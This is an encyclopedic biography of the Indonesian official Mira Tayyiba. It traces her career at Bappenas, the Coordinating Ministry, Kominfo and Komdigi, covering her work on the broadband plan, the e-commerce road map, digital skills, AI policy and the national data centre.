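# Mira Tayyiba: Indonesian civil servant and former secretary-general of Kominfo

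## What did Mira Tayyiba study, and what did she do before joining Kominfo?

Mira Tayyiba is an Indonesian civil servant who trained as an electrical engineer and has spent most of her career on telecommunications and digital-economy policy. She was secretary-general of the Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo), and since January 2025 she has been a director general in its successor, the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi).

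### Ranks and ministries

Indonesian ministries rank their managerial posts in echelons, with echelon I at the top. A 2014 civil-service law renamed the ranks, but officials still use the old names. The head of a subdirectorate belongs to echelon III and runs a small unit on a single subject. An assistant deputy, despite the junior-sounding English title, is an echelon II official who handles one subject inside a coordinating ministry and is roughly equal to a director. Expert staff (*staf ahli*) is the title of a single echelon I official who advises a minister on a named subject and has no branch to run. Directors general each head a policy or technical branch, while the secretary-general runs the ministry's planning, budget and staff. These posts rank equally, half a step above expert staff.

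In *Be ambitious, work smart, and enjoy the process*, an essay on the website of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, Tayyiba describes the secretary-general's job as coordinating the programmes, budgets and personnel of all the technical directorates general so that the ministry works as one unit. She oversaw eight echelon II posts.

Before joining Kominfo, she worked at Bappenas and the Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs (the Coordinating Ministry). Bappenas, the Ministry of National Development Planning, writes the government's long- and medium-term development plans. The Coordinating Ministry aligns the work of the economic ministries. Kominfo regulated telecommunications and information technology and ran public programmes in digital infrastructure and skills.

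### Education and posts

Tayyiba took a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Indonesia in 1996 and a Master of Science in the same subject at Northeastern University in Boston in 1998. The source for both is Komdigi's *Mira Tayyiba*, her official profile on the ministry's public-information site. Komdigi also lists three training courses, all of them about the digital economy more than about engineering:

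- e-Commerce and Telecommunication, from the governments of Singapore and the United States (2016)
- Digital Economy and South East Asia, from the government of Singapore and Google (no year)
- a course on the "fourth industrial revolution" from Indonesia's Ministry of Industry, the organisation United in Diversity and Tsinghua University in China (2018)

In 2017 she received the *Satyalancana Karya Satya XX Tahun*, a state medal for long service.

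| Years | Post | Indonesian title | Ministry | Echelon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | Head of the Subdirectorate for Post, Telecommunications and Informatics | Kepala Subdirektorat Pos, Telekomunikasi, dan Informatika | Bappenas | III |
| 2015–2017 | Assistant Deputy for Regional Economic Competitiveness | Asisten Deputi Peningkatan Daya Saing Ekonomi Kawasan | Coordinating Ministry | II |
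| 2017–2019 | Assistant Deputy for Creative Economy Development | Asisten Deputi Pengembangan Ekonomi Kreatif | Coordinating Ministry | II |
| 2019–2020 | Expert Staff for Economic Relations and Human Development and Culture | Staf Ahli Bidang Hubungan Ekonomi dan Pembangunan Manusia dan Kebudayaan | Coordinating Ministry | I |
| From 2020 | Expert Staff for Digital Transformation, Creativity and Human Resources | Staf Ahli Bidang Transformasi Digital, Kreativitas, dan SDM | Coordinating Ministry | I |
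| 2020 or 2023 (sources conflict) to 2025 | Secretary-general | Sekretaris Jenderal | Kominfo | I |
| Since 13 January 2025 | Director General of Digital Government Technology | Direktur Jenderal Teknologi Pemerintah Digital | Komdigi | I |

The date in the last row comes from SEAToday (2025), an Indonesian news outlet that covered the swearing-in. Nearly everything above it comes from the ministry profile. Komdigi also keeps an earlier version of that profile online, from her time as secretary-general. It lists the same early posts in almost the same words, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

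### The broadband plan

Tayyiba ran the Bappenas subdirectorate for nine years, longer than she has held any other post in the table. Komdigi singles out her work from that period coordinating the drafting of the Indonesia Broadband Plan 2014–2019 (*Rencana Pitalebar Indonesia*).

Outside accounts are consistent with this but don't fully confirm it. Bappenas began the plan after President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono made internet access a national priority, according to *Connecting People. Transforming Nations* (2022), a brochure from USAID, the American government's aid agency. USAID paid for technical help through its Global Broadband and Innovations programme, whose specialists designed the consultation and interviewed people working in government reform, health, education, logistics and procurement. The brochure doesn't name the official in charge of the drafting, but it does name Tayyiba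 in connection with one part of the plan, the reform of the Universal Service Obligation fund.

Such a fund collects money from telecoms companies and spends it on places the market serves badly. Indonesia had used its own to put satellite-linked telephones in remote villages. USAID credits Tayyiba and Woro Indah Widiastuti, the official who oversaw the fund, with seeing that its $460 million would do more good in lasting broadband networks. The contractor Integra then worked with Bappenas to compare Indonesia's rules with practice abroad, and the advisers recommended quicker decision-making and better training for the fund's administrators. Tayyiba told USAID that the main recommendation to take effect was to spend the money on "the connectivity ecosystem, not only infrastructure issues". USAID's brochure is about its own project and is predictably warm about both women, but Tayyiba's point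 closely matches the law. The first of the plan's main policies is to redirect the fund towards the whole broadband "ecosystem", beyond infrastructure and rural areas. This is the best evidence from outside her own ministry that she contributed to the plan's content.

Yudhoyono signed the plan as Presidential Regulation 96 of 2014 (Presiden Republik Indonesia, *Rencana Pitalebar Indonesia 2014*, 2014) on 15 September 2014, although USAID puts the signature in October. Integra's *Indonesia Launches 5-Year National Broadband Plan* dates the public launch to 15 October and gives the budget as Rp 278 trillion, worth over $22 billion at the time.

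The starting point was low. In the 2012 figures that the regulation cites, fixed broadband reached 1.1% of the population and mobile broadband 22.2%, and service cost 7.4% of GDP per head. The regulation defines broadband as a secure, always-on connection that can carry voice, video and data together, at 2 megabits per second (Mbps) or more on a fixed line and 1 Mbps or more on a mobile one. Its targets for the end of 2019 differ between town and country:

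| Target for 2019 | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed broadband, share of population | 30% | 6% |
| Fixed broadband, share of households | 71%, at 20 Mbps | 49%, at 10 Mbps |
| Buildings with a connection of 1 gigabit per second | 10% | no target |
| Mobile broadband at 1 Mbps, share of population | 100% | 52% |

The price of service was to fall to at most 5% of average monthly income per head. The priority sectors were government, health, education, logistics and procurement, the same five in which the consultants had done their interviews. There were also six flagship programmes. The physically largest was the Palapa Ring, a fibre-optic backbone to every district and city in the country. The other five were to build shared ducts for competing operators' cables, test wireless broadband in rural areas, give the government a single secure network and integrated data centres, reform the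 universal service fund, and support technical training and domestic manufacturing.

Private companies were to lead construction, and the state was to build only where they did not. Kominfo was to regulate the sector and combine the operators' plans. Bappenas combined the plans at the national level, and a national council on information and communication technology (ICT) dealt with strategic problems.

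The country missed its fixed-line targets by a wide margin. A year before the deadline, fixed broadband had reached 9.38% of households, or 6.3 million customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia struggling to achieve fixed broadband target* (2018). Benyamin Sura, Kominfo's director for broadband development, explained that people preferred mobile connections. Fixed broadband kept growing, but slowly for such a large country. The OECD's *Extending broadband connectivity in Indonesia* reports 13.4 million fixed subscriptions in 2022, up from 2.3 million in 2010. The 2022 total was 4.9 per 100 inhabitants, still below the 6% that the plan had set for rural areas alone, three years after the deadline.

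Mobile broadband went much better. It stood at 96% of the population in late 2018, according to The Jakarta Post. On the OECD's classification, 18.5% of Indonesians lived in rural areas in 2015. Even if everyone still without mobile broadband had lived there, it would have reached more than three quarters of the rural population, against a target of 52%. (The urban target of 100% is harder to judge from a national figure.)

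Prices seem to have come down to about the intended level, though perhaps late. The OECD gives the monthly price of a basic fixed subscription in 2022 as 60.2 dollars and annual GDP per head as 14,687 dollars, both adjusted for purchasing power, so a subscription cost 4.9% of a month's GDP per head. The regulation also used GDP per head for its baseline, although it differs from income. Speeds are now far above what the drafters asked for. Komdigi's performance report *Laporan Kinerja DJID 2025* (2026) gives 51.84 Mbps for fixed connections and 63.51 Mbps for mobile.

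The weakness of 2014 persists. The World Bank (2025) found that Indonesia lags its neighbours in fixed broadband adoption and mobile speeds. *Komdigi Siapkan Target Jaringan Fiber Optik di 90 Persen Kecamatan* (Evandio, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the government aims to bring fibre to 90% of subdistricts and mobile broadband to 98% of the population within five years. Both targets are for network reach, but the old plan fell short on household subscriptions, and a fibre cable in a subdistrict does not mean that households there subscribe.

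Tayyiba was personally responsible for little of this record, good or bad. She coordinated the plan's drafting from an echelon III post and left Bappenas in 2015, the plan's first full year. The operators, Kominfo and many other ministries had to carry it out, and she joined Kominfo only after the plan's period had ended.

### At the Coordinating Ministry

In 2015 she moved up an echelon to a post that was nominally outside telecommunications. As assistant deputy at the Coordinating Ministry, she was responsible for the economic competitiveness of regions, while another official, Eddy Satriya, was responsible for ICT and utilities. She still worked on telecommunications, however. The programme of the ITU's *Regional Forum on Reshaping Policy and Regulatory Landscape for Accelerating Broadband Access* (2015), a meeting in Jakarta of the United Nations telecoms agency, lists her as presenting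 the broadband plan for the Coordinating Ministry on 9 September 2015, so she must have moved before that September. Satriya chaired a session the next day.

In 2017 she became assistant deputy for the creative economy, where her main documented work was on e-commerce. The government had announced a road map for the sector in its fourteenth package of economic reforms. The Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *Main Points of 14th Economic Policy Package* explains that the government drew up the road map because Indonesia had no national plan for e-commerce and some existing rules did not help the sector grow. The government estimated that the sector would be worth $130 billion in 2020 and wanted 1,000 technology entrepreneurs, with businesses worth $10 billion, by then.

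The package described a road map for 2016–2019. President Joko Widodo signed the regulation only on 21 July 2017, so the final version covers 2017–2019 and its makers had lost a year before they began. This is Presidential Regulation 74 of 2017, or Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Peta Jalan Sistem Perdagangan Nasional Berbasis Elektronik (Road Map E-Commerce) Tahun 2017-2019* (2017). It has eight areas of action:

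- funding
- taxation
- consumer protection
- education and human resources
- communications infrastructure
- logistics
- cyber security
- the creation of a unit to manage the road map itself

The government had 26 programmes to finish in these areas by 2019, according to DailySocial's *Perpres Roadmap for E-commerce, the Government's New Way to Make Rules Clear*.

Most of the areas belonged to other ministries, which explains the large oversight structure. The Coordinating Minister for Economic Affairs chaired a steering committee with a deputy chair and 19 members, including the ministers of finance, trade and transport and the governor of the central bank. The committee had to report to the president every six months. Below it were an implementing team, a group of prominent advisers, and the management unit (*Manajemen Pelaksana*), which organised the technical work from within the Coordinating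 Ministry.

According to her Komdigi profile, Tayyiba was a member of the implementing team, which represented the participating institutions, and deputy head of the management unit, which kept their work moving. The profile is the only source for these roles, because the regulation names no one and leaves the team's membership to a ministerial decree. From 2017 to 2019 she was also Indonesia's contact on e-commerce in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

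Tayyiba may also have first had a sizeable staff in the creative-economy post. In her essay, she recalls starting out as a team of one and getting "a real staff of 15 or 20 people" only after 20 years, which would be about 2018 by her own count of her years in government.

She reached echelon I in 2019, when she became expert staff for economic relations and human development and culture. In 2020 she moved to another advisory post, for digital transformation, creativity and human resources, which was much closer to her earlier work. Komdigi gives only the titles and years of these two posts.

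### The national ICT council

According to both versions of the profile, Tayyiba has been Deputy Secretary II on the executive team of the National Information and Communication Technology Council (*Dewan Teknologi Informasi dan Komunikasi Nasional*) since 2014, alongside several of her other positions. The council had to deal with strategic problems in the broadband plan and, with the planning minister, monitor its progress.

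Bappenas' decree *Perubahan Kedua atas Keputusan Menteri Perencanaan Pembangunan Nasional/Kepala Badan Perencanaan Pembangunan Nasional* (2021) confirms her seat on the team for 2021. The planning minister signed it on 30 July 2021 and backdated it to 4 January. It amends the October 2014 decree that set up the team, so the profile's starting year is at least plausible. The team drafts general ICT policy, studies problems and proposes solutions, and coordinates with local governments, state companies and business. It also gives advice before the government approves ICT programmes that involve more than one ministry. The 2021 decree added digital transformation to its work.

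Most of the government officials on the team are members because of the office they hold. The Ministry of Finance's seat, for example, goes to its director general of budget. Tayyiba is listed by name, without an office, so changing ministries would not in itself have ended her membership. It is less certain that she is still a member. The later profile lists her on the council "until now", but the earlier one uses the same phrase, and Komdigi may have copied it.

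### The early dates

The profile's first dated post begins in 2006, eight years after her master's degree, but her own account starts much earlier. In the Huawei essay, Tayyiba says she has worked for the government for about 24 years, first at Bappenas for 17 years, then at the Coordinating Ministry for five, and at Kominfo since 2020. The essay is undated, but she wrote it while Indonesia was chairing the G20's working group on the digital economy, in 2022.

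Her figures are consistent with one another. Counting back five years from 2020 gives 2015, which is also when the profile lists her change of ministries, and counting back another 17 gives 1998. Counting back 24 years from 2022 also gives 1998. However, the profile lists only nine years at Bappenas, from 2006 to 2015, and gives no post for the period of about eight years from 1998 to 2006.

Tayyiba received the "XX" class of the medal in 2017. According to the profile of another official, Komdigi's *Mochamad Hadiyana*, this class rewards 20 years as a civil servant, which suggests she started in 1997. That is a year earlier than her own account implies, and a year before she completed her degree in Boston. She said "about" 24 years, so this difference is small, and the eight years without a post are a larger gap.

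## How did she become secretary-general of Kominfo, and what did she do in the post?

Tayyiba became secretary-general of Kominfo on 23 December 2020, when the minister, Johnny G. Plate, swore her in. She succeeded Rosarita Niken Widiastuti, who had retired from the civil service. The exact date comes from KominfoNext (2021), the ministry's in-house magazine, whose staff interviewed her about three weeks later.

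### The date of her appointment

The later version of her official Komdigi profile almost certainly has the wrong starting year for her term, which it lists as 2023 to 2025. She appeared with Plate as secretary-general at a press conference on 30 December 2020, and Rosyid (2021), in *KOMINFO*, used the title for her in a news report in April 2021. The earlier version of the profile ends Widiastuti's term in 2020, and Tayyiba's Huawei essay gives 2020 as the year hers began.

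The in-house magazine's staff had no obvious reason to get the date wrong a few weeks after the event, though their assessment of her work is less reliable because she was their secretary-general and headed the masthead. Komdigi doesn't explain why it gives 2023. The change of ministers that year may have something to do with it, or someone may have mistyped a digit. If the magazine's date is right, she held the post for just over four years, until 13 January 2025.

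### How she came to the post

KominfoNext doesn't describe how the government chose her. She was new to Kominfo but knew the subject, having come straight from the Coordinating Ministry, where she was advising on digital transformation. She told the magazine that she had never pictured herself in the post, although she had long wanted to work in telecommunications, for an operator or a regulator. She traced that interest to the Palapa satellite, which carried television across Indonesia when she was a child, and in particular to a quiz show on Friday afternoons.

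According to the interview, Bappenas gave her the scholarship for her master's degree in Boston, so she had a tie to that ministry before she graduated in 1998. If she was already on its staff when she left for the United States, that would explain why her long-service medal implies a start in 1997. She recalled entering telecommunications at its most exciting time, around when the 1999 Telecommunications Law was passed, but she didn't name her first post.

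She was the third woman in a row to become secretary-general, which Komdigi describes as historic in the earlier profile. Farida Dwi Cahyarini held the post from 2016 to 2018 and Widiastuti from 2019 to 2020. Their predecessors were Ashwin Sasongko (2005–2009), Basuki Yusuf Iskandar (2009–2013) and Suprawoto (2013–2016). Widiastuti attended the press conference of 30 December as one of Plate's special staff, a week after handing over the post.

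### The ministers she served

Plate was minister from 23 October 2019, according to *Kominfo*, a page from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, until 19 May 2023, according to ANTARA's *Presiden Joko Widodo lantik Budi Arie Setiadi jadi Menkominfo* (2023). Kominfo then had no minister of its own for two months. VOI's *President Jokowi Officially Inaugurates The New Minister And Deputy Minister Of Communications* reports that the coordinating minister for political, legal and security affairs then handed the ministry over to Plate's successor. The coordinating minister had presumably been in charge in the meantime.

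The successor, Budi Arie Setiadi, was sworn in on 17 July 2023, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *President Jokowi Appoints New Communications Minister, Five Deputy Ministers* (2023). Nezar Patria joined him as deputy minister and stayed on after the change of government in 2024, when Kominfo became Komdigi. Tayyiba's third minister, Meutya Hafid, headed the renamed ministry and, as SEA Today reported, moved Tayyiba to a new post in January 2025.

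### What the job involved

The secretary-general answers directly to the minister under a regulation on Kominfo's organisation (Kominfo, 2021). The regulation also lists the branches Tayyiba had to coordinate, including four directorates general. In her interview with KominfoNext, she said these had grown out of different parts of government and still had different working cultures.

| Directorate general | Where it came from, in Tayyiba's account |
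|---|---|
| Resources and Equipment for Post and Informatics | The old post and telecommunications administration |
| Post and Informatics Operations | The old post and telecommunications administration |
| Informatics Applications | A newer creation, for internet content and applications |
| Public Information and Communication | The government's former information service |

The ministry also had an inspectorate general, an agency for research and staff development, and four expert staff. Tayyiba's secretariat handled planning, budgets, staff, state property, archives and public relations, and coordinated the drafting of regulations. Its planning bureau combined the proposals of the echelon I units into a single road map.

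She told the magazine that each directorate general had been busy with its own functions and had paid little attention to whether its output could be useful to another. She credited Plate with improving this by holding frequent plenary meetings, where the heads of the ministry's branches learned what the others were doing. She wanted the technical staff to meet in the same way, though the pandemic made large gatherings impossible. She also said she preferred to learn how Kominfo worked before changing it, and quoted an Indonesian proverb roughly equivalent to "when in Rome, do as the Romans do".

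Tayyiba had watched Kominfo from Bappenas for years, and she described how its role outside the ministry had changed. Between 2006 and 2015, she said, people still spoke of an ICT sector, and Kominfo was the only government body that dealt with its industry. By 2021 every ministry used digital technology, so Kominfo had to help health, education or trade officials use it, as well as supply the infrastructure. She said this required good data. E-commerce, for example, had spread throughout the country, but most of the activity was still in the west, above all on Java and Sumatra.

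The ministry had a strategic plan for 2020–2024 and a much longer road map. The road map called for building foundations from 2020, improving services from 2025 and expanding to the whole country from 2030, with the goal of making Indonesia a "digital leader" by 2040. Tayyiba, who had coordinated the broadband plan, said that in her experience one could always write a plan, but carrying it out was the part that needed strengthening.

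### The fivefold budget

Her first widely reported message to the staff came on 4 January 2021, twelve days after she took office, at a meeting called *Menkominfo Menyapa* ("the minister greets"). The ministry's leaders attended in person and 1,500 employees joined online. Kominfo's 2021 budget was five times its initial 2020 budget, and Tayyiba told the staff that they would have to "run five times faster" and improve their aim and teamwork by the same factor.

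She can have had little role in securing this money, since the year's budget was already in place when she arrived, but she did have a role in spending it, because planning and budgets were part of her job. In the interview, she compared money and staff to petrol and said that finding more of both was one of the problems she would have to deal with. The magazine's editors named economic recovery and ICT infrastructure as the main challenges for the year.

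During the pandemic, her secretariat had to provide facilities where employees could work safely and still meet measurable targets. The ministry introduced flexible workspaces to reduce the risk of infection in its offices.

### The G20 working group

In 2022, Indonesia held the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and Kominfo chaired its Digital Economy Working Group. Tayyiba describes the work as intense in her Huawei essay. The visible part ran from March to September, but preparation began the year before. She told her team to enjoy it, since Indonesia would have to wait another 20 years for the same opportunity.

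Her exact role in the working group is harder to establish. She writes as someone who helped to run it, but says that Kominfo chaired it and claims no title in it for herself. Several of the stories that ANTARA, the national news agency, has tagged with her name are about the G20. One is about an exhibition on digital transformation that the ministry was preparing for the working group, and another is about the group's need to collaborate with the G20's engagement groups, through which business and civil society take part. The tag suggests that she was one of the people who spoke publicly for the ministry on the subject, although the headlines credit the ministry.

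The only topic she mentions from the group's discussions is the digital gender gap. She writes that women in poorer countries find it harder to access and use digital technology, and that governments should respond with training and support for women's businesses. At the end of 2020, Plate had said that Indonesia consistently argued in the G20 and other international forums for data to cross borders lawfully, fairly, transparently and reciprocally, with respect for each country's sovereignty over its data. Tayyiba's essay doesn't cover that debate or what the working group finally agreed.

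### Digital skills and women in technology

Kominfo was running large training programmes before she arrived. By the end of 2020, its Digital Talent Scholarship, which offers intermediate training, had taught about 58,000 people, 34,333 of whom had earned national or international certificates. Siberkreasi, a separate movement that taught basic digital literacy, had won a United Nations prize that year. Plate gave these figures at the press conference of 30 December, and the results they describe predate Tayyiba's term.

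As secretary-general she often promoted such programmes. On 21 April 2021 she spoke at the prize-giving for a letter-writing competition in honour of Kartini, the Javanese advocate of women's education. Rosyid reported that she urged young people to avoid online bullying, hoaxes and fraud, and not to spread hate speech or extremist ideas. The national literacy programme addressed similar problems. In her essay she describes it as training for women, children and families, with tools for spotting hoaxes and dealing with harassment.

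She spoke most often about women's access to technology. In the second half of 2023, she and Budi Arie received a group of officials on a national leadership course, and VOI's *Secretary General Of Kominfo Reveals Two Keys To Using Digital Technology* reported her remarks. She said that few women were attracted to science and engineering, and that those who used digital technology also needed better skills. She asked the visiting officials to pay more attention to women and to make it easier for women who owned small firms to do business online. As evidence of progress, she cited the Digital Entrepreneurship Academy, where 61% of participants were women, though she also described the academy as focused on women, which makes the figure less surprising.

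She also cites research by the United Nations and Pulse Lab Jakarta, a data-research centre, in which 54% of women used digital technology for business, compared with 39% of men. She takes this to mean that women can manage the technology once they understand it properly. But she doesn't explain which women and men the researchers counted. If they counted only people who were already online, the figures leave out the women a literacy programme most needs to reach.

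When she arrived, women held two of the eight echelon II posts under her in the secretariat. By the time of the essay, they held four. She says she put competence first when choosing senior officials, and she credits her parents with teaching her not to judge people by gender. The change is small, but it is the clearest one she describes as her own, and one of the few results in her account that depended largely on her decisions.

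### Civil servants and digital competence

Tayyiba also wanted government employees to get better at using technology. She had raised this with the ministry's new recruits at the start of 2021, when she told them that promotion now depended on performance and that nobody could succeed alone. She said Indonesian civil servants no longer deserved their old reputation for being slow and rising through the ranks while doing nothing.

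In early 2023 she returned to the subject at a webinar on digital literacy for Kominfo's own staff. According to OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, she said the public judged civil servants partly by its satisfaction with their services, both online and in person. She urged them to keep training and to use digital tools to become more productive.

OpenGov Asia cites a 2021 report in which only 19% of Indonesian workers had even a basic understanding of digital technology, and 6% had intermediate skills. The national digital literacy index rose from 3.49 to 3.54 in 2022, a twentieth of a point. The site quotes Tayyiba as calling this a rise of half a point, though the error may have been hers or the translator's. Such a small improvement strengthens her case for more training.

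Kominfo's main answer was the Government Transformation Academy, a branch of the Digital Talent Scholarship for civil servants. It taught basic ICT, graphic design, video production and junior network administration, and any civil servant who met the criteria could apply. These skills are useful in an office but more basic than the artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing that Tayyiba mentioned in the same speech.

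### Artificial intelligence

Her recorded remarks on AI are few and mostly brief. In January 2021 she listed it with robots, 3D printing and cloud computing among the technologies that Indonesia's digital transformation would draw on. At the 2023 webinar she warned that the country would fall further behind unless it used such technologies honestly and prudently. That November the ministry's magazine devoted an issue to AI (Kominfo, 2023). Her name heads the masthead, but this doesn't show that she wrote any of the issue.

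The ministry's main step on AI during her term was a circular on ethics, which Budi Arie signed on 19 December 2023 and presented three days later (VOI, *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2023). It asks AI-programming businesses and public and private operators of electronic systems (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2024) to follow principles such as inclusivity, transparency, accountability and the protection of personal data (Mondaq guide). Budi Arie said at the launch that the circular was not legally binding (VOI, *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*) and that Indonesia would deal with violations under its existing laws on electronic transactions and personal data. He was the ministry's spokesman on the circular, and Tayyiba has no known public statement about it.

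Tayyiba spoke for the ministry about the AI rules that should follow the circular. On 6 January 2025, a week before she left the post, Nezar Patria held a meeting in Jakarta on a more detailed regulation to complement it. *Indonesia eyes detailed national regulation on artificial intelligence*, by Farhan A and Nurfitra, which The Star (2025) also ran, quotes her as favouring a "horizontal approach". By this she meant general rules in line with the same two laws that Budi Arie had named, with technical questions in fields such as health and education handled separately for each use. She added that ministries would have to cooperate, because "working alone is not a viable option". Patria had left open whether the president or the minister would issue the new rules. According to Mondaq, the government had a draft presidential regulation on AI ethics dated 27 January 2026.

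## What has she been responsible for since January 2025?

On 13 January 2025 Meutya Hafid moved Tayyiba from secretary-general to director general of digital government technology, a post of equal rank. She went from coordinating the whole ministry to running one of its branches. It is the first directorate general she has headed.

Her successor as secretary-general, Ismail, was sworn in at the same ceremony. He had been director general of resources and equipment for post and informatics, SEA Today reported. According to *Ismail*, his official Komdigi profile, he has a doctorate from the Bandung Institute of Technology and had earlier been a director of telecommunications and of broadband development. He therefore already had experience inside the ministry, unlike Tayyiba when she became secretary-general. In her reported remarks, Meutya expressed general confidence that the new officials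 would do their jobs well, but she didn't explain why the two had changed posts.

### The reorganisation

Kominfo had four directorates general and Komdigi has five. The legal basis for the new ministry is Presidential Regulation 174 of 2024, and Ministerial Regulation 1 of 2025 covers its internal organisation, according to Komdigi's *Rencana Strategis Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital Tahun 2025-2029* (2025), the ministry's five-year strategic plan. Meutya appointed a head for each branch on the same day:

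- Digital Infrastructure: Wayan Toni Supriyanto, who had run Post and Informatics Operations at Kominfo
- Digital Government Technology: Mira Tayyiba
- Digital Ecosystem: Edwin Hidayat Abdullah
- Digital Space Oversight: Alexander Sabar
- Public Communication and Media: Fifi Aleyda Yahya, a former newsreader

At least one of these branches, Fifi's, is an old one under a new name. It used to be the directorate general for public information and communication (Lingkar.news, 2025). Meutya pointed to the word "media" in its new title when she asked Fifi to work more closely with the press.

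The origin of Tayyiba's branch is less obvious, but part of it seems to come from Kominfo's Informatics Applications branch. Komdigi's *Perubahan Data Pejabat Nama Domain Instansi* (2026), her branch's procedure for government domain names, still cites a 2022 decree by the director general of Informatics Applications. If part of her branch did come from there, a single branch used to handle both internet content and the government's own use of technology, which are now handled separately.

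### What her branch does

Indonesian government computing is very fragmented. In 2023, 629 central and local agencies ran 2,700 data centres and more than 24,000 public-service applications, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia shifting to more collaborative data centre strategy* (2025). The strategic plan also lists poor coordination within government among the problems of the previous five years. Much of the work of Tayyiba's branch is an attempt to bring these systems together. Its main known units are:

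| Unit | Work |
|---|---|
| Directorate of Strategy and Policy for Digital Government Technology | Policy on how public bodies use digital technology |
| Directorate of Digital Government Applications | Government applications, including the service for registering government domain names |
| Directorate of Digital Government Infrastructure | The government cloud, data-centre policy and infrastructure security |
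| National Data Centre Service Office (*Balai Layanan Pusat Data Nasional*) | Managing the national data centre and helping agencies use it |

A national data centre houses the servers and data that agencies would otherwise keep in their own server rooms. A government cloud gives agencies storage and computing power over a network, so they don't have to buy the machines. In Ministerial Regulation 18 of 2025, Komdigi (2025) placed the service office under the director general of digital government technology, which makes Tayyiba formally accountable for how it runs. The infrastructure directorate, a separate unit, was still recruiting in May 2026, when Komdigi (2026) advertised for contract staff, including two technicians for a cloud operations centre and one person to help draft data-centre policy.

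In August 2026, the applications directorate released a new version of its service for registering government domain names, which end in .go.id for public bodies and .desa.id for villages. Agencies that use the service can now pay instantly, protect their accounts with a second login step and let sub-accounts manage a domain, according to Komdigi's letter to them, *Pemberitahuan Rilis Aplikasi Domain.go.id Versi 2026* (2026). The old version was to stay available until 30 November. The directorate's head, Yessi Arnaz F., signed the letter and sent the director general a copy.

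Some of the director general's work is routine paperwork. When an agency changes the official in charge of its domain name, the director general apparently has 30 minutes to forward the request to the applications directorate. The whole procedure should take three hours and 40 minutes.

### The national data centre

The 2014 broadband plan called for integrated government data centres. When Tayyiba took over the branch more than ten years later, the government was still building its first national data centre, PDN-1, in Cikarang, West Java.

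The centre's opening was repeatedly delayed. ANTARA's *Penguatan pusat data nasional untuk jamin ketahanan ruang digital* gives a target of late March 2025. On 2 May Meutya was aiming for an operational trial in June, according to VOI's *Komdigi Targets PDN 1 Operational Trial In June* (2025). In August the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN) was still testing the centre's security, and agencies were using a temporary one. Meutya said the centre had to pass stress tests first because the security of public data depended on it, according to ANTARA's *Komdigi Ministry still testing feasibility of National Data Center 1*.

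Money was also short. Ismail asked parliament for an extra Rp 9.69 trillion for the ministry's 2025 budget, including Rp 280 billion in foreign financing to complete the Cikarang centre, according to VOI's *Komdigi Asks For A Budget Added Rp9.69 Trillion*. Tayyiba's branch wrote to PDN-1's users about security on 9 November 2026, so it must have begun serving at least some agencies by then.

Tayyiba's fullest known statement as director general is a keynote speech on this subject at the Digital Transformation Indonesia Conference & Expo, held in Jakarta on 6 and 7 August 2025. She said that the government would no longer develop and manage a single data centre by itself. Private cloud companies and data-centre operators could take part if they met the ministry's standards, and she wanted them to help design the system as well as supply equipment. She linked the change to the national development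 plan for 2025–2029, which calls for agencies to work together and share data.

The reasons came from a government evaluation of the centralised model. Data centres are expensive and compete with many other priorities in the budget. The agencies also vary greatly in how well they manage data. Some saw the national centre as little more than storage, while the Ministry of Health was already using AI in public services. Security incidents at the temporary centre had shown the importance of quick recovery, which the government expected cloud services to handle better than dedicated buildings.

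Her remaining reason was that not all data needs the strictest protection. The government sorts it into open, restricted and confidential data. GovInsider reports that open data could go into the national centre, while cloud companies might manage the other two kinds. One would expect a government to keep its most sensitive data in its own building, so the outlet may have reversed the arrangement. Tayyiba said in the same speech that data must stay in Indonesia under "the highest security classification", which is hard to reconcile with three levels of protection.

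Spreading the data seems sound in terms of cost and recovery. If one site fails, agencies can restore their services from another, provided they have kept copies there. But under the shared model, the government must now also check the security of companies it does not run. Tayyiba answered that the rules were clear and that providers had to be open to audit. Whether this works will depend on how good the audits are, and the speech came too early to offer evidence on that.

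She said all this was meant to change how public services treat people. Agencies had designed their services separately, around their own needs, so citizens had to enter the same personal details repeatedly. In future, she said, citizens would "only need to provide their data once", and the agencies would be responsible for sharing it. That would be a much larger change than a new building, because it also requires hundreds of agencies to connect their applications.

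### Results for 2025

Komdigi's *Laporan Kinerja 2025*, which Meutya signed on 13 April 2026, covers Tayyiba's first year. Digital government is one of the report's eight fields of work. The measures closest to her branch are the reliability of government applications and the capacity of the temporary data centre. The report also includes a plan for moving agencies from that centre to PDN-1.

These measures come under a broader objective on broadband connectivity, which the ministry judges by a national digital transformation index. The score was 55.52, or 109% of the 50.80 target. The ministry notes that this score is from 2024. It therefore does not show what Tayyiba's branch achieved in 2025, and the index is too broad to measure the work of one directorate general.

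Komdigi as a whole spent Rp 10.59 trillion in 2025, or 94.95% of the budget left after the government froze part of it. That figure doesn't show whether agencies got better digital services for the money.

### The digital transformation committee

Under Presidential Regulation 83 of 2025, the government also created the Committee for the Acceleration of Digital Transformation, a body above the ministries, to speed up the same work. Its chairman is Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan, who also heads the National Economic Council. Komdigi is responsible for digital infrastructure, applications and data coordination, and shares responsibility for cyber security with BSSN, according to VOI's *Komdigi Supports The Committee For Accelerating Digital Transformation To Present GovTech AI*.

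This list overlaps heavily with the work of Tayyiba's branch, but she has no documented role on the committee. Meutya, speaking for the ministry, said its team would oversee the technical side, including the choice of technology. Tayyiba would be an obvious member of that team, though this is only an inference from her post.

The committee's main project is "GovTech", a set of digital systems for public services that will use AI. Luhut estimated that it could save Rp 350–400 trillion by making the bureaucracy more efficient and moving services online, and that this would help reduce the budget deficit up to 2026. Even the lower figure is more than 30 times Komdigi's total spending in 2025. The estimate needs a good deal of caution because it covers potential savings and comes from the project's chairman. The timing was also optimistic, because Luhut was still reporting to President Prabowo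 Subianto on the system's progress on 9 June 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *President Prabowo Pushes Acceleration of AI-Based GovTech to Strengthen State Governance* (2026).

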